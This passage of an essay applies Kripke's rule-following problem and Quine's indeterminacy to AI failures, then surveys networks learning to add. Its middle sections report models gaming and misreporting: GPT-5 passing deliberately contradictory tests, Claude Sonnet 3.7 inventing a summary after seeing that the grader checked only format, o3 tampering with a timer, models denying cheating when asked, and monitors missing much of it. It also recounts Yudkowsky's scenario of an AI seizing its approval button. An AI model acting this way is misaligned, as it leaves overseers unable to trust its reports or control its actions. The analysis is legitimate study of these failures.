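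Quine had already distinguished a shortage of evidence from the absence of any fact. *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation* (Quine, 1970) starts from physics. Past observations don't determine which physical theory is true, since a future observation may conflict with a theory that fits them. Past and future observations together don't determine it either, because some events go unobserved. Quine thinks even all *possible* observations wouldn't be enough, so two theories could contradict each other and both fit everything anyone could observe.

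He then imagines a linguist translating the work of a foreign physicist. The linguist has correctly matched all the foreigner's reports of observations with English ones. Theories A and B both fit every possible observation. Even if the linguist accepts A herself, she can translate the foreigner as believing either A or B. She can't settle the choice by showing him new data, because both theories fit it, or by asking him, because he replies in the language she is trying to translate. Quine says that the problem "is not one of hidden facts" that brain science might uncover. He doubts that it even makes sense to ask what the foreigner really believes.

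This argument is more general than Quine's famous example of "gavagai", a word that a native speaker uses when a rabbit appears. The word might refer to rabbits, to brief stages of rabbits or to parts still attached to rabbits. Quine complains that readers took the example to be the basis of his doctrine. He concedes that a translator who has decided which foreign expressions correspond to our plurals, pronouns and "same as" can find out what "gavagai" refers to by asking. An agent can ask the owner about a doubtful word in the same way, because they treat nearly all of their language as shared and she can use the rest of it to explain that word.

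The philosopher A. W. Moore's *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* sets out when the distinction between underdetermination and indeterminacy applies. Two accounts must contradict each other and fit the same possible evidence, and one of them must be true. The choice between them is indeterminate only if no fact makes that one true and the other false. Quine takes all facts to be physical facts, in a broad sense, so he holds that two translations compatible with exactly the same physical states of the world don't disagree about any fact. The cases that matter to engineers are usually easier, because a further test would separate the two accounts.

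Moore thinks Quine is not entitled to draw this line, because it brings back a distinction Quine rejected, between sentences true by virtue of meaning and sentences true by virtue of fact. He lists several ways to avoid the problem: one could say that there is always a fact that decides between the accounts, that there are no facts beyond what the evidence can settle, or that we should stop talking about "facts of the matter" altogether. The dispute is about what remains undecided once all the possible evidence is in, so it does not affect what the owner could learn by giving the agent a table that contains a married couple.

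A claim that there is no fact of the matter also needs support. In Newton's theory, the gravitational potential has a numerical value at each point in space, and adding the same constant to every value doesn't change how anything moves. Physicists conclude that the absolute values represent nothing. Norton stresses that this conclusion is *about gravity* and depends on the factual assumption that only differences in potential matter. Two hypotheses that look interchangeable may still describe different things.

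### Four tests for a particular failure

The following procedure is not any author's doctrine. It turns what Kripke's sceptic grants his opponent into questions that one can ask about a particular failure:

1. *Full information.* Would the question survive if we knew every fact about the system and the people who made and used it?
2. *Presupposition.* Does calling the outcome a failure assume that somebody had a determinate intended reading?
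3. *Generality.* Does the doubt apply equally to systems that succeed, and to a human assistant?
4. *Intervention.* Would more data, a clearer sentence or a question to the user have changed the outcome?

Answering yes to the full information or generality test suggests that someone is asking the constitutive question, while a yes to the presupposition or intervention test suggests an ordinary failure.

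The sceptic lets Jones cite any fact, so we can imagine a complete file on the couple's lost row, with the developer's scoring formula, the training tables, the network's weights, the text that the model received, and everything that went through the owner's mind. An engineer could in principle use this file to work out why the row disappeared. If somebody then asks what made it true that the owner meant *duplicate* by "duplicate", the sceptic will say that the file contains no answer. The file has to leave out the statement "she meant identical in every field", because non-reductionists count that as a fact and including it would answer the question trivially.

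Nobody has such a file, but it isn't necessary. If someone can name one obtainable fact that would settle the matter, such as what the agent does with a second couple, they are asking about evidence.

The presupposition test concerns what a complaint assumes. When the owner says that the agent deleted the wrong row, she assumes that her instruction, read correctly, would have spared it. Suppose a consultant tells her that the agent failed because no fact settles what anyone means. If that were true, there would be nothing she meant for the agent to depart from, so the explanation would remove her reason for calling the deletion a failure. She could still regret losing the second spouse's details, but she would be complaining about a bad result rather than a misreading.

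The sceptic's doubt about meaning is general. The arguments for it depend only on what it is to have content, so they "would apply to anything said to possess content", as Boghossian says in a remark quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Kripke's doubt applies equally to the agent that deleted the row, a better agent that would have kept it, a temporary worker who cleans the table by hand, and the owner herself. It therefore can't explain why one of them lost the data.

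This test is easy to misapply because people misread instructions too. A temporary worker might well have matched customers by email address. That would show that the instruction was ambiguous, but not that the problem was the one Kripke raised. His doubt about meaning also covers cases that nobody finds ambiguous, such as two identical rows.

The sceptic responds to every clarification by reinterpreting its words, as he did with "same colour". The agent has no such policy. If the owner tells it to delete only rows that match in every field, it may well keep the couple, and she can check by running it on a copy of the table. If an intervention changes the outcome, the failure had an ordinary cause, and the constitutive question remains as open as before. An intervention that changes nothing doesn't show that the problem is philosophical, because the model may be unable to follow the instruction,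 or its training may have given it a habit that one sentence can't change.

A strange failure can have an ordinary cause. Suppose that an agent really does behave as the deviant rule in the philosopher's example describes, deleting exact copies until midnight and then deleting the records of customers who share a postcode. An engineer reads the logs, finds a scheduled job that swaps one settings file for another at midnight, and removes the job. By every test, this is an ordinary fault, even though the behaviour had the same form as quus. Similarly, a calculator that prints 5 for 68 + 57 needs repair, and repairing it requires no knowledge of Kripke.

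### What simplicity can and cannot settle

Many people first respond to quus by saying that plus is simpler. This is a good response for an engineer making a prediction, who can also quantify how much simpler plus is.

Suppose she has a sealed adding device, and has watched it give correct sums for numbers up to 56. She considers two hypotheses, that it computes plus and that it computes quus. Before looking at any data, she gives each hypothesis a probability (its *prior*) that halves with every extra bit it takes to write down:

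P(*h*) ∝ 2^(−*L*(*h*)), where *L*(*h*) is the length of hypothesis *h* in bits.

To write down quus she needs everything that she needs for plus, together with a comparison to 57 and the alternative answer 5. Say that this costs 15 more bits: 6 for the number 57, 3 for the number 5, and 6 for the comparison and the instruction to branch. The odds are then

P(plus) / P(quus) = 2^15 = 32,768.

Both hypotheses predicted all the answers she has seen equally well, so the data leave these odds unchanged. Quus-like functions with thresholds from 58 to 68 would also give 5 for 68 + 57. If each of them takes at least as many bits to specify as quus does, the total chance that the device will print 5 is still at most about 1 in 2,700.

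She could be wrong, and the device's answers could reveal it. Suppose that 99% of the time it gives the right value of whichever function it computes, and that one time in a thousand it slips and gives the other function's value. She asks for 68 + 57 and gets 5. The odds in favour of plus fall by a factor of 990, to about 33 to 1. She asks for 70 + 80 and gets 5 again. If slips are independent, quus now leads by about 30 to 1, so two answers have overturned a strong preference for the simpler hypothesis.

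Her preference also depended on the language in which she measured length. In a language with Kowalenko's versions of quus and quinus as its basic functions, quus is short and plus needs the extra clause. If that clause again adds 15 bits, a second engineer who used this language would begin with odds of 32,768 to 1 in favour of quus, and would expect the device to answer 11, which is 68 minus 57. The formula for the prior gives no reason to prefer either engineer's language. When Rudolf Carnap objected that grue is not a simple property, Goodman similarly replied that whether a property is simple depends on the terms one starts with. Kowalenko compares this to drawing a graph, since any curve becomes a straight line on suitable axes.

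The choice of language is a limited problem for prediction, because two correct sums of large numbers would change the second engineer's mind, by the same calculation in reverse. When a network learns from examples, its inductive bias plays the same role as the language, and experimenters can measure that bias.

Jones can now take the place of the device. Kripke rejected the suggestion that we should conclude she meant addition because that is the simpler hypothesis. *The paradox and the solution* (2020), a course handout on his book, explains the point with his example of electrons. We can't observe electrons directly, so we accept a hypothesis about them partly because it explains things simply. A higher being who could observe them would have no use for simplicity. Simplicity can guide *us* to the truth about electrons only because there is something there for such a being to observe.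 The sceptic claims that if the same being looked into Jones's mind, it would find nothing that constituted her meaning addition rather than quaddition. If so, the calculation may assign a probability of 99.997% to her having meant addition, but it doesn't show what would make that hypothesis true.

The sceptic can sharpen the contrast by choosing a version of quus that differs from addition only for numbers too long for Jones to add. The extra clause still takes more bits to state, so the prior still favours addition. But no answer she could give would change the odds, because both hypotheses predict every answer she is disposed to give. By contrast, the engineer's odds for the sealed device were about what it would print next.

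Some people use simplicity without treating it as a guide to an independent fact. Quine let simplicity guide translation, since attributing theory B to the foreigner might give shorter and more direct translations than attributing A, but he didn't think this revealed what the foreigner really believed. An instrumentalist about science similarly prefers simple theories because they organise observations well, and denies that they describe anything behind the observations. According to the handout, this position is not very different from the sceptic's own.

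Lewis held that the naturalness of a property is part of what *makes* Jones mean addition, rather than a sign that she does. He can therefore accept what Kripke's argument shows, which is that simplicity is no use as evidence until we know what it is evidence for.

### Cases that strain the tests

The full-information test picks out some questions that nobody needs to ask. Suppose a calculator accepts numbers of up to eight digits. Does it compute addition, or a function that matches addition up to eight digits and gives 5 for anything longer? A complete description of what the circuit does and would do doesn't settle this, so the question passes the test even though the calculator has never made a mistake. The two functions differ only on inputs the calculator can't accept, whereas any wrong answer somebody has seen is part of its actual behaviour. One can therefore ask the constitutive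 question about a system that works perfectly, and being able to ask it about a faulty system doesn't explain the fault.

Philosophers also disagree about which questions stay open once all the evidence has been gathered. Someone who accepts Warren's dispositional theory thinks that a full enough account of what Jones would do in normal conditions settles what she means, even by "plus". But they need a theory of meaning to draw that conclusion from her behaviour, whereas the engineer who traced the couple's missing row needed no such theory.

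The tests can give mixed results when an intention is incomplete, like the owner's about rows that differ only by a stray space. Even full information may not settle whether her instruction covered those rows, which seems to support the sceptic. But the generality and intervention tests matter more here, and they indicate ordinary practical ambiguity. If the agent deletes such a row without asking, the owner can fairly complain that it should have asked.

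The presupposition test does not prove that there are facts about meaning. A defender of Kripke's sceptical solution can agree that the agent failed, because on that view people may call a use of a word wrong when it departs from what the community agrees on. Wright (1984) describes such a "thinner" notion of correctness, which does without objective meaning. He adds that a whole community is ultimately no better off than a single speaker with respect to objective meaning. The thinner notion is enough for the owner's complaint if the community agrees. It only partly agrees about "duplicate", since people who clean data use both a narrow definition and a broad one. A defender of the sceptical solution may therefore be unable to say whether the agent got it wrong until the owner explains which definition she was using.

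## When the written objective is not what was meant

The developer scores the cleaning agent by the share of email addresses that appear only once. This formula lacks the ambiguity of the word "duplicate", since anyone who runs it on the same table gets the same figure. But it gives the table without the second spouse a higher score than the accurate table the developer wanted.

A computer can't directly optimise what a developer wants, so the developer picks a *proxy*, something measurable that usually goes along with it. The system tries many behaviours during training, which reinforces the ones that raise the proxy. This works well as long as the easiest way to raise the proxy is to do the job better. A specification failure occurs when the system finds a way to raise it without doing the job better.

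Whether another way exists is partly a mathematical question. Let J_P(π) be the average proxy score of a policy π (a complete way of behaving), and let J_W(π) be its average score by the author's real wish. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_P(π′) > J_P(π) and J_W(π′) < J_W(π),

so that switching from π to π′ raises the score and makes the outcome worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves that if policies may mix their actions in any random proportions, nearly every proxy is hackable. The exceptions are proxies that rank all policies exactly as the wish does, and the trivial case in which one of the two functions is constant. With a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

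The theorem guarantees only that a bad switch exists, and training may never find it. The theorem also assumes that the author's wish is a second function as exact as the proxy, and Kripke's sceptic would not accept that assumption.

### A boat race and an arcade game

A well-known specification failure comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the company's researchers trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever actions lead to more reward. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers assumed this score would reflect how well the agent raced.

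The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets. It steered in a large circle and timed its movements to hit each target just as it reappeared. The agent caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% higher on average than human players.

If we set the human average at 100, the circling boat earned 120. Suppose the researchers had added a bonus for finishing. Any bonus above 20 would have put an ordinary human race ahead of endless circling, although an agent might then have circled for a while and finished late. A better repair would make circling worthless. DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a "shaping" reward, meaning one that the agent collects on the way to its goal, and points out that such rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are *potential-based*. A potential-based reward gives every position *s* a value Φ(*s*) and pays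 the agent the change in value when it moves:

reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ = Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Without discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, the intermediate terms cancel over a whole journey, so the total reward is Φ(end) − Φ(start). A boat that returns to where it began earns nothing overall. If Φ is the distance covered along the course, the boat earns reward by advancing and loses it by turning back.

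The other case comes from Qbert, an arcade game in which a small orange creature hops between platforms while enemies chase it. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained networks to play it with an evolution strategy, a simple method from the 1970s. In each round, their program made 798 copies of a network, added random noise to the 1.7 million adjustable numbers in each copy, let every copy play, and ranked the copies by score. It then moved the network towards the best 50:

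θ_new = θ + σ(*w*₁ε₁ + *w*₂ε₂ + … + *w*₅₀ε₅₀).

θ stands for the network's numbers, σ for the size of the noise, ε₁ for the noise that produced the best copy, ε₂ for the noise that produced the second best, and so on. The weights *w* are larger for higher-ranked copies. The formula uses the score only to rank the copies, and it has no term for what anybody wanted the creature to do.

One of the resulting networks gathered a few points and then, instead of trying to complete the level, waited until an enemy was right beside its character and jumped off the platform. The enemy followed and died. The character lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for a new one, and the network repeated this over and over. The researchers had let training games continue after the first lost life because they wanted to allow strategies that, like this one, spanned several lives.

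Another network completed the first level and then hopped about, apparently at random. The game did not advance to the next round, the platforms began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million. The researchers could not explain why. The network did not achieve this reliably, scoring low in 22 of 30 test games.

### Applying the tests

Neither case raises Kripke's question. A recording of the boat race, together with the game's code, would account for every point the agent earned, and OpenAI has said what it wanted instead. The sceptic can still ask what made it true that the researchers meant *finishing the race* by those words, but that doesn't explain why the boat circled, because he could ask the same if it had finished first.

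The presupposition test asks whether calling something a failure assumes that somebody had a definite reading in mind. Its result is less obvious for Qbert. Chrabaszcz and colleagues were comparing training methods by the scores they reached, and they list the exploits among their method's achievements. The loop was a success for that purpose, but it is a failure for someone who wants the creature to complete levels, as the game's designers presumably did. So before we call something a specification failure, we have to know whose wish we are measuring it against, and we can usually find out by asking them.

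The intervention test depends here more on reasoning than on experiments. If a training game ended with the first lost life, the Qbert loop could not happen. OpenAI proposed several remedies for CoastRunners, including human demonstrations and a small amount of human feedback, but did not report trying them. It also warned that the remedies could fail. An agent that learned from many racing games that driving off the road carries a small penalty might wrongly conclude the same where the stakes are higher. Chrabaszcz and colleagues noticed that in Space Invaders and Alien their agents sometimes pursued large rewards and neglected the main objective. They attributed this to leaving the rewards uncapped, whereas other researchers sometimes cap them. That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by running a capped version.

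### Knowing what was wanted and doing something else

The network that steered the boat learned only from the score. A language model also receives a request in words, and it has learned a good deal about what people usually want when they make such requests. We say that a model knows the intended reading if it can state that reading correctly, whether or not models have beliefs. The evidence so far is mixed on whether specification failures become rare in systems that know the intended reading.

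In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took existing coding tasks and altered their tests, the short programs that check the finished code, to contradict the tasks' written descriptions. They told the models to give the description priority over the tests, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty one. Any model that passed the tests had therefore broken an instruction.

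On tasks from real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time when the researchers had changed one expected value in a test, and 54% when they had added a test that contradicted an existing one. On short programming puzzles with one changed value, it passed 2.9% of the time.

Some of this could be misreading, because wording made a large difference on the puzzles. In the version with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under looser instructions and 1% under the strictest. The loosest instructions told models to follow the description *and* pass every test, which was impossible, so a model that chose the tests had not clearly misunderstood anything. On the software projects, however, strict instructions only lowered the rate from 66% to 54%. Giving GPT-5 a way to hand a faulty task back to a human helped much more, cutting the rate from 54% to 9%. This option didn't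 make the description clearer, so most of the cheating probably did not come from misreading it.

Models do similar things outside programming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings, five of which involved no coding. In the sales setting, a model could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. Every leading model tested exploited the scoring at least some of the time in most settings. In one transcript, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise several articles and found that one file was empty. It read the program that would evaluate its work, saw that the program checked only the format, and submitted an invented summary.

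The same researchers compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to reasoning problems. The later model in each pair exploited its task 32% to 170% more often than the earlier one. Telling models not to use a particular exploit brought the rate close to zero in the sales setting but had much less effect on the coding tasks.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues admit that some of their tasks may contain ambiguities they missed. They reply that in most settings at least one model rarely exploited the task. This is reasonable evidence that a model could work out the intended reading, but it doesn't show that the models that exploited the task had worked out that reading.

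What models write is better evidence on that point. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 trained to produce a separate report after each answer, listing the explicit and implicit instructions it should have followed and which ones it had broken. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. In its working, the model wrote that the counts had to be exact and that this was hard to ensure. It then wrote a letter whose sentences were not the right lengths, but put "(12)" or "(18)" after each one anyway. In its report, it wrote that it had not complied. The model had therefore stated the requirement correctly both before and after failing to meet it.

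In tests that OpenAI designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to report it in 4.4% of cases. Most of these unreported breaches came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed. But OpenAI had rewarded this model for honest reports, and other models are less forthcoming. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. We can't tell from such a denial whether the model knew what the testers wanted.

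METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has run into the problem repeatedly. Zhong and colleagues cite its 2025 finding that OpenAI's o3 had interfered with the clock that timed its work. By June 2026, cheating was common enough to disrupt one of METR's main measurements, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours (with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400) if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. It also thinks that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

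Newer comparisons find very large differences between developers. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Grok cheated 78% of the time, Gemini 75% and Claude Opus 5.5 11% on CheatBench, a test by the non-profit Center for AI Safety. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the security company Gray Swan measured rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash across 25 scenarios. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that models from those two companies took the top seven places.

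*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) calls such failures a structural consequence of optimising proxies with capable models, which may explain why they recur. But if models differ this much on the same scenarios, how often they cheat must depend heavily on how their developers built and trained them.

### The argument about wishes

The difference between knowing and acting is also central to a long argument about *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk. Yudkowsky imagines a device that brings about any outcome you specify. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you ask for her to be far from its centre. The building explodes and throws her body through the air. You could add that she must be alive, and then that she must be unhurt, but Yudkowsky argues that no short list of physical conditions captures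 what you want.

Matthew Barnett, a critic of Yudkowsky's wider views, accepts the parable but thinks people have drawn the wrong lesson from it. For years they used it to argue that AI is dangerous partly because nobody can write down what humans want in enough detail. Language models seem to have made that easier. A developer who can't define a good rescue can describe the situation to a model and ask whether the outcome is what the person wanted. Barnett also expects supervisors to stay in control of the systems they train, because judging work is usually easier than producing it and supervisors can use other tools to help.

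Yudkowsky replies that the essay was about the complexity of what we need to get *inside* the system. He argues that even a perfect judge in a box would not be enough, because nobody knows how to make an AI pursue what the judge approves of. The judge also has to exist physically, for instance as a person who presses a button. A capable enough system might drug the person to get the button pressed, or seize the button itself.

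On the evidence above, Barnett is right that models can often state the intended reading, including requirements that nobody wrote down, but his confidence in supervision has less support. When Zhong and colleagues used language models to look for cheating, the monitors caught 86–89% of it on the short puzzles but only 42–65% on the larger software tasks. OpenAI also deliberately trained a model on scores from a weaker one. As training went on, the weaker model rated the trained model's answers as more accurate, while a stronger judge rated them as less accurate.

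Yudkowsky is right that a system can have the intended reading available and act on something else. But developers still seem able to influence what today's models pursue. GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9% when it had a way to hand tasks back, and some models almost never cheat on Gray Swan's scenarios. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that these tests provide little evidence about a system able to overpower its supervisors, which is the case that worries him. METR has a related concern that future models may misbehave less in tests because they have learned to avoid detection.

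Barnett and Yudkowsky both assume there is a fact about what the person in the burning-building story wanted. They disagree about how much it helps for a machine to be able to state that fact, so their argument is about the predictive question.

### Does a formula need interpreting?

The sceptic has a better case about the written objective itself. A reward function is a string of symbols, so he can say that the developer may have meant quus when she wrote a plus sign in her scoring formula. Running the formula on a computer doesn't answer the sceptic because, as with Kripke's calculator, only the designer's purposes determine which outputs are correct and which are faults.

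The Qbert bug shows how this could matter. The game's designers would presumably say that a score of nearly a million was incorrect because it came from a fault, but the program did award the points. The "scoring rule of Qbert" could therefore mean either the rule the designers had in mind or the one their program carries out. The second rule is the relevant one for predicting the agent's behaviour, because training used the score the program produced. The researchers didn't know why the program produced that score, but that is an ordinary question about its code.

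A designer can even write a reward that behaves like quus. Suppose a game keeps its score in an eight-bit counter, which can hold nothing above 255. When an agent with 255 points earns one more, the counter shows 0. The counter matches addition up to 255 and differs from it after that. We could describe it as a device that adds but goes wrong at 256, or as one that correctly computes a different function, in which 255 plus 1 is 0. The right description may depend on what the designer wanted, and perhaps the sceptic can show that even this doesn't settle the question. Under either description, the agent's score drops to 0, and training will discourage it from earning the 256th point.

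Interpretation affects the result when part of the scoring is in words. METR's definition of cheating includes strategies "disallowed by the task", so somebody has to judge what a task disallows. A developer may also have a second model grade answers against written criteria, which it could apply in a way she didn't intend. These are cases of practical ambiguity, and she can address them by rewriting the criteria and regrading the same answers. She has even less to interpret with the eight-digit counter. She can find its limit in the code and raise it, whichever function she thinks the counter was computing.

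## Networks trained to add, and whether they learn plus or quus

There are 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and both numbers are below 57 in 3,249 of them. Suppose an engineer trains a network on the sums of those 3,249 pairs and no others, and lets it output any whole number from 0 to 198. The training data leave the other 6,751 pairs open, so the number of functions that fit the data perfectly is

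199^6,751, or about 10^15,520.

Addition and quus are two of these functions. Nearly all the others give answers that follow no pattern once either number reaches 57.

A network that picked one of these functions at random would have a 1 in 199 chance of getting 68 + 57 right, and the same chance on every other pair it hadn't seen. Real networks can do far better, so something besides the data, called their inductive bias, must favour some functions over others. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues that any learning method a computer can run, including deep networks, must make restrictive assumptions of this kind.

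Some of the bias exists before training begins. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) finds that networks with random weights compute simple functions more often than complex ones. The number of layers and the training algorithm can add further biases. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) describes an "unbiased learner", which is equally likely to learn any function that fits its data, up to a chosen limit on complexity. If the limit is high, this learner does badly on new cases because so many functions fit the data. Both papers study functions with yes-or-no outputs, which are simpler than addition.

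The engineer can find out what the network learned to compute without understanding the bias that led to it. She runs the trained network on 68 + 57. If it prints 125, it doesn't compute quus as Kripke first defined it, and if it prints 5, it doesn't compute addition. She could also run all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and the resulting table would completely describe what the network does in that range.

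A wrong answer should be interpreted with care, though, because a network that has never seen "68" has had no chance to learn which number the symbol stands for. A fairer experiment withholds certain pairs of numbers but includes every number somewhere in the training data.

### A hole in the addition table

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, ran such an experiment on the same table of 10,000 sums. They further trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on every sum outside the square where both numbers are from 40 to 60. The square contains 441 sums, so about 10^1,014 functions fit the training data.

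GPT-2 answered correctly near the edges of the square but failed in the middle. When the researchers instead trained it on a random 70% of the table, it got every withheld sum right, so a lack of examples didn't cause the failure. It also succeeded when they shrank the square's sides to 10. These results suggest that GPT-2 was relying on nearby sums.

When the researchers trained GPT-2 to write out each addition digit by digit, it could now answer 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48. The second sum needs the step 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column, and every pair that needs this step was inside the square.

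Notation also mattered. When Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a larger model from Meta, to add in base nine with ordinary digits, no obvious hole appeared. A hole did appear when they replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, although the arithmetic was the same. GPT-3.5 was much less affected. On base-nine sums with ordinary digits, it got 97.5% right inside a large withheld square, compared with almost 100% when the researchers withheld sums at random. An engineer can therefore measure inductive bias by choosing which examples to withhold, and can change it by changing the model, the notation or the steps the model writes out.

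Hu and colleagues call a model "rule-based" if its accuracy doesn't depend on having seen similar cases, and "case-based" if it does. This distinction is useful, but it differs from the one between plus and quus, because a network that reliably computed quus would be as rule-based as one that reliably added, provided its training examples included numbers on both sides of 57.

### Longer numbers

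In Kripke's example, the unseen numbers are the large ones, not a patch in the middle. Barman and colleagues also left larger numbers out of training when they tested six language models, all small by current standards. They trained each model on 50,000 addition problems with numbers up to a certain length, then tested it on slightly longer ones. They counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. The last two columns of the table show results for models that also had help representing numbers.

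| Model | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy at trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer | 1–2 digits longer, with help | 3–4 digits longer, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | 30.2% | 0% | 0% | 58.3% | 1.4% |
| OPT-125M | 6 digits | 36.4% | 0% | 0% | 59.0% | 1.5% |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% | 59.3% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
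| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

Without help, GPT-2 and OPT-125M had barely learned to add at the trained lengths, so little can be inferred from their scores of zero on longer numbers. The other four models had learned much more, but their accuracy still collapsed on longer numbers.

The researchers tried six remedies. For the three smallest models, they replaced each number in the text with an encoding of its value, lined up its digits by column, and added a separate component to produce the answer. For the larger models, they kept the ordinary text and supplied numerical information alongside it. The "with help" columns show the results of these two remedies. The third, an "Abacus" scheme, labels each digit with its column. It raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 0% to 73% on numbers one or two digits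 too long, and to 34% on those three or four digits too long. The labels contain no procedure for carrying, so Barman and colleagues reasonably conclude that inductive bias accounts for most of the improvement.

They tested the other three remedies on a different task, judging whether every number in a sequence is positive. They stated the rule in the prompt, trained models to write a running verdict after each number, and replaced the formula that a transformer (the usual kind of network in language models) uses to weight different parts of its input. Stating the rule and training on running verdicts both extended the range, but accuracy still fell sharply on long sequences.

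Those results don't show how well the same remedies would work for addition. Hu and colleagues had more success when they combined a stated rule with training. They trained GPT-3.5 on just 100 worked examples, with numbers of up to five digits. The answers quoted the relevant line of an addition program before showing the result of running it. The model then got over 95% of 12-digit sums right. Most of its remaining errors were slips in basic operations, such as removing two digits from a list instead of one.

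*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) also reports this collapse, in models trained on numbers of one to eight digits. At nine digits, an ordinary transformer got about 59% of the symbols in its answers right, even though the researchers supplied the correct earlier symbols at each step. At 32 digits, every model averaged between 15% and 17%.

The failure may have little to do with adding. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) includes a test in which Mamba, a network of a different design, only had to copy two numbers into a command for a calculator. It did this perfectly with five-digit numbers, but that success extended little or not at all to longer ones. The calculator would have done the addition, so the model's weakness was in handling longer inputs.

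One cause is the positional encoding, which marks where each symbol stands in a sequence. A longer input can contain positions that the network never met in training. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, therefore train with randomly chosen position values, so that fewer of the values in longer inputs are unfamiliar. *Distance generalization in transformers* (2026) reviews an earlier finding that leaving out positional encoding can work better. It also notes that too little variety in the training data encourages shortcuts based on position.

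Better encodings and formats can greatly extend the range of lengths a network can add. According to a comparison in *Position as Probability* (2025), the original Abacus system learned from 20-digit sums and got 97.9% of 100-digit sums right. In the same comparison, a method that fixes how the network distributes its attention went from six digits to 50 without an error. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes a model that started with at most 16 digits and reached 100 with near-perfect accuracy. It wrote numbers with the last digit first, and in each round it trained on its own answers to problems one digit longer. The method required no changes to positional encodings or architecture.

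Networks designed for step-by-step computation have generalised further. *Rational Transductors* (2026) trained one on numbers of 10 to 40 digits, and it made no errors in tests of up to 1,000 digits. A standard transformer scored 0% on numbers longer than those in its training data. In *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026), some networks trained on step-by-step demonstrations with numbers of at most three digits could add numbers of 5,000 digits, the longest tested. Success varied with the training schedule, and more training did not always help.

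### What the collapse shows

Kripke's problem doesn't predict that a network will collapse on longer inputs, although Barman and colleagues write that a model which has learned only regularities tied to its training data "will collapse on longer inputs as the plus/quus problem predicts". In Kripke's story, Jones answers 125, and the sceptic asks what makes that the right way to go on. The sceptic could ask the same about the network that handled 1,000 digits perfectly, since its record also fits a function that gives 5 for any number with more than a million digits. Because this doubt applies even to a network that succeeds, it can't explain why other networks collapse.

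The experiments suggest that the networks' outputs have ordinary causes. Each network's weights are fixed after training, so there is a fact about what it outputs for a given seven-digit sum, and Barman and colleagues found that output by running the network. Relabelling the digits changed the result. Someone who knew the architecture, data and weights in full could in principle have worked out the outputs in advance.

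Barman and colleagues also say that stronger positional biases, more supervision of intermediate steps or tool use might extend the range further. They consider this consistent with their argument, because such measures add structure that finite use doesn't supply. But if failure supports the Kripkean argument and success is consistent with it, accuracy measurements can't test it.

Their results do support the more modest claim that good accuracy at or near the training lengths is weak evidence of good accuracy far beyond them. This is a sound warning for benchmark designers. The problem is ordinary underdetermination, and testing on longer sums reduces the uncertainty.

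They could reply that every batch of tests is finite, so some length always remains untried. *Differentiable Exact Learning* illustrates this by deliberately constructing spurious controllers that reproduce the training demonstrations just as the successful networks do, so the demonstrations alone didn't single out addition. But tests aren't the only source of evidence. *Sketchpad* (2026) cites a proof that certain small networks, trained to favour short descriptions, add numbers of any length. It acknowledges that certifying a system from examples can be hard in general, and avoids this by restricting its system to a finite set of inputs.

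*Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025) also discusses quus alongside networks that fail on longer inputs, but proposes a different response. It studies symmetries that help determine how a function on short lists extends to longer ones, and suggests that similar symmetries could help networks generalise to longer inputs as intended. In a network, such a symmetry would be another inductive bias.

### Dispositions and shared practice

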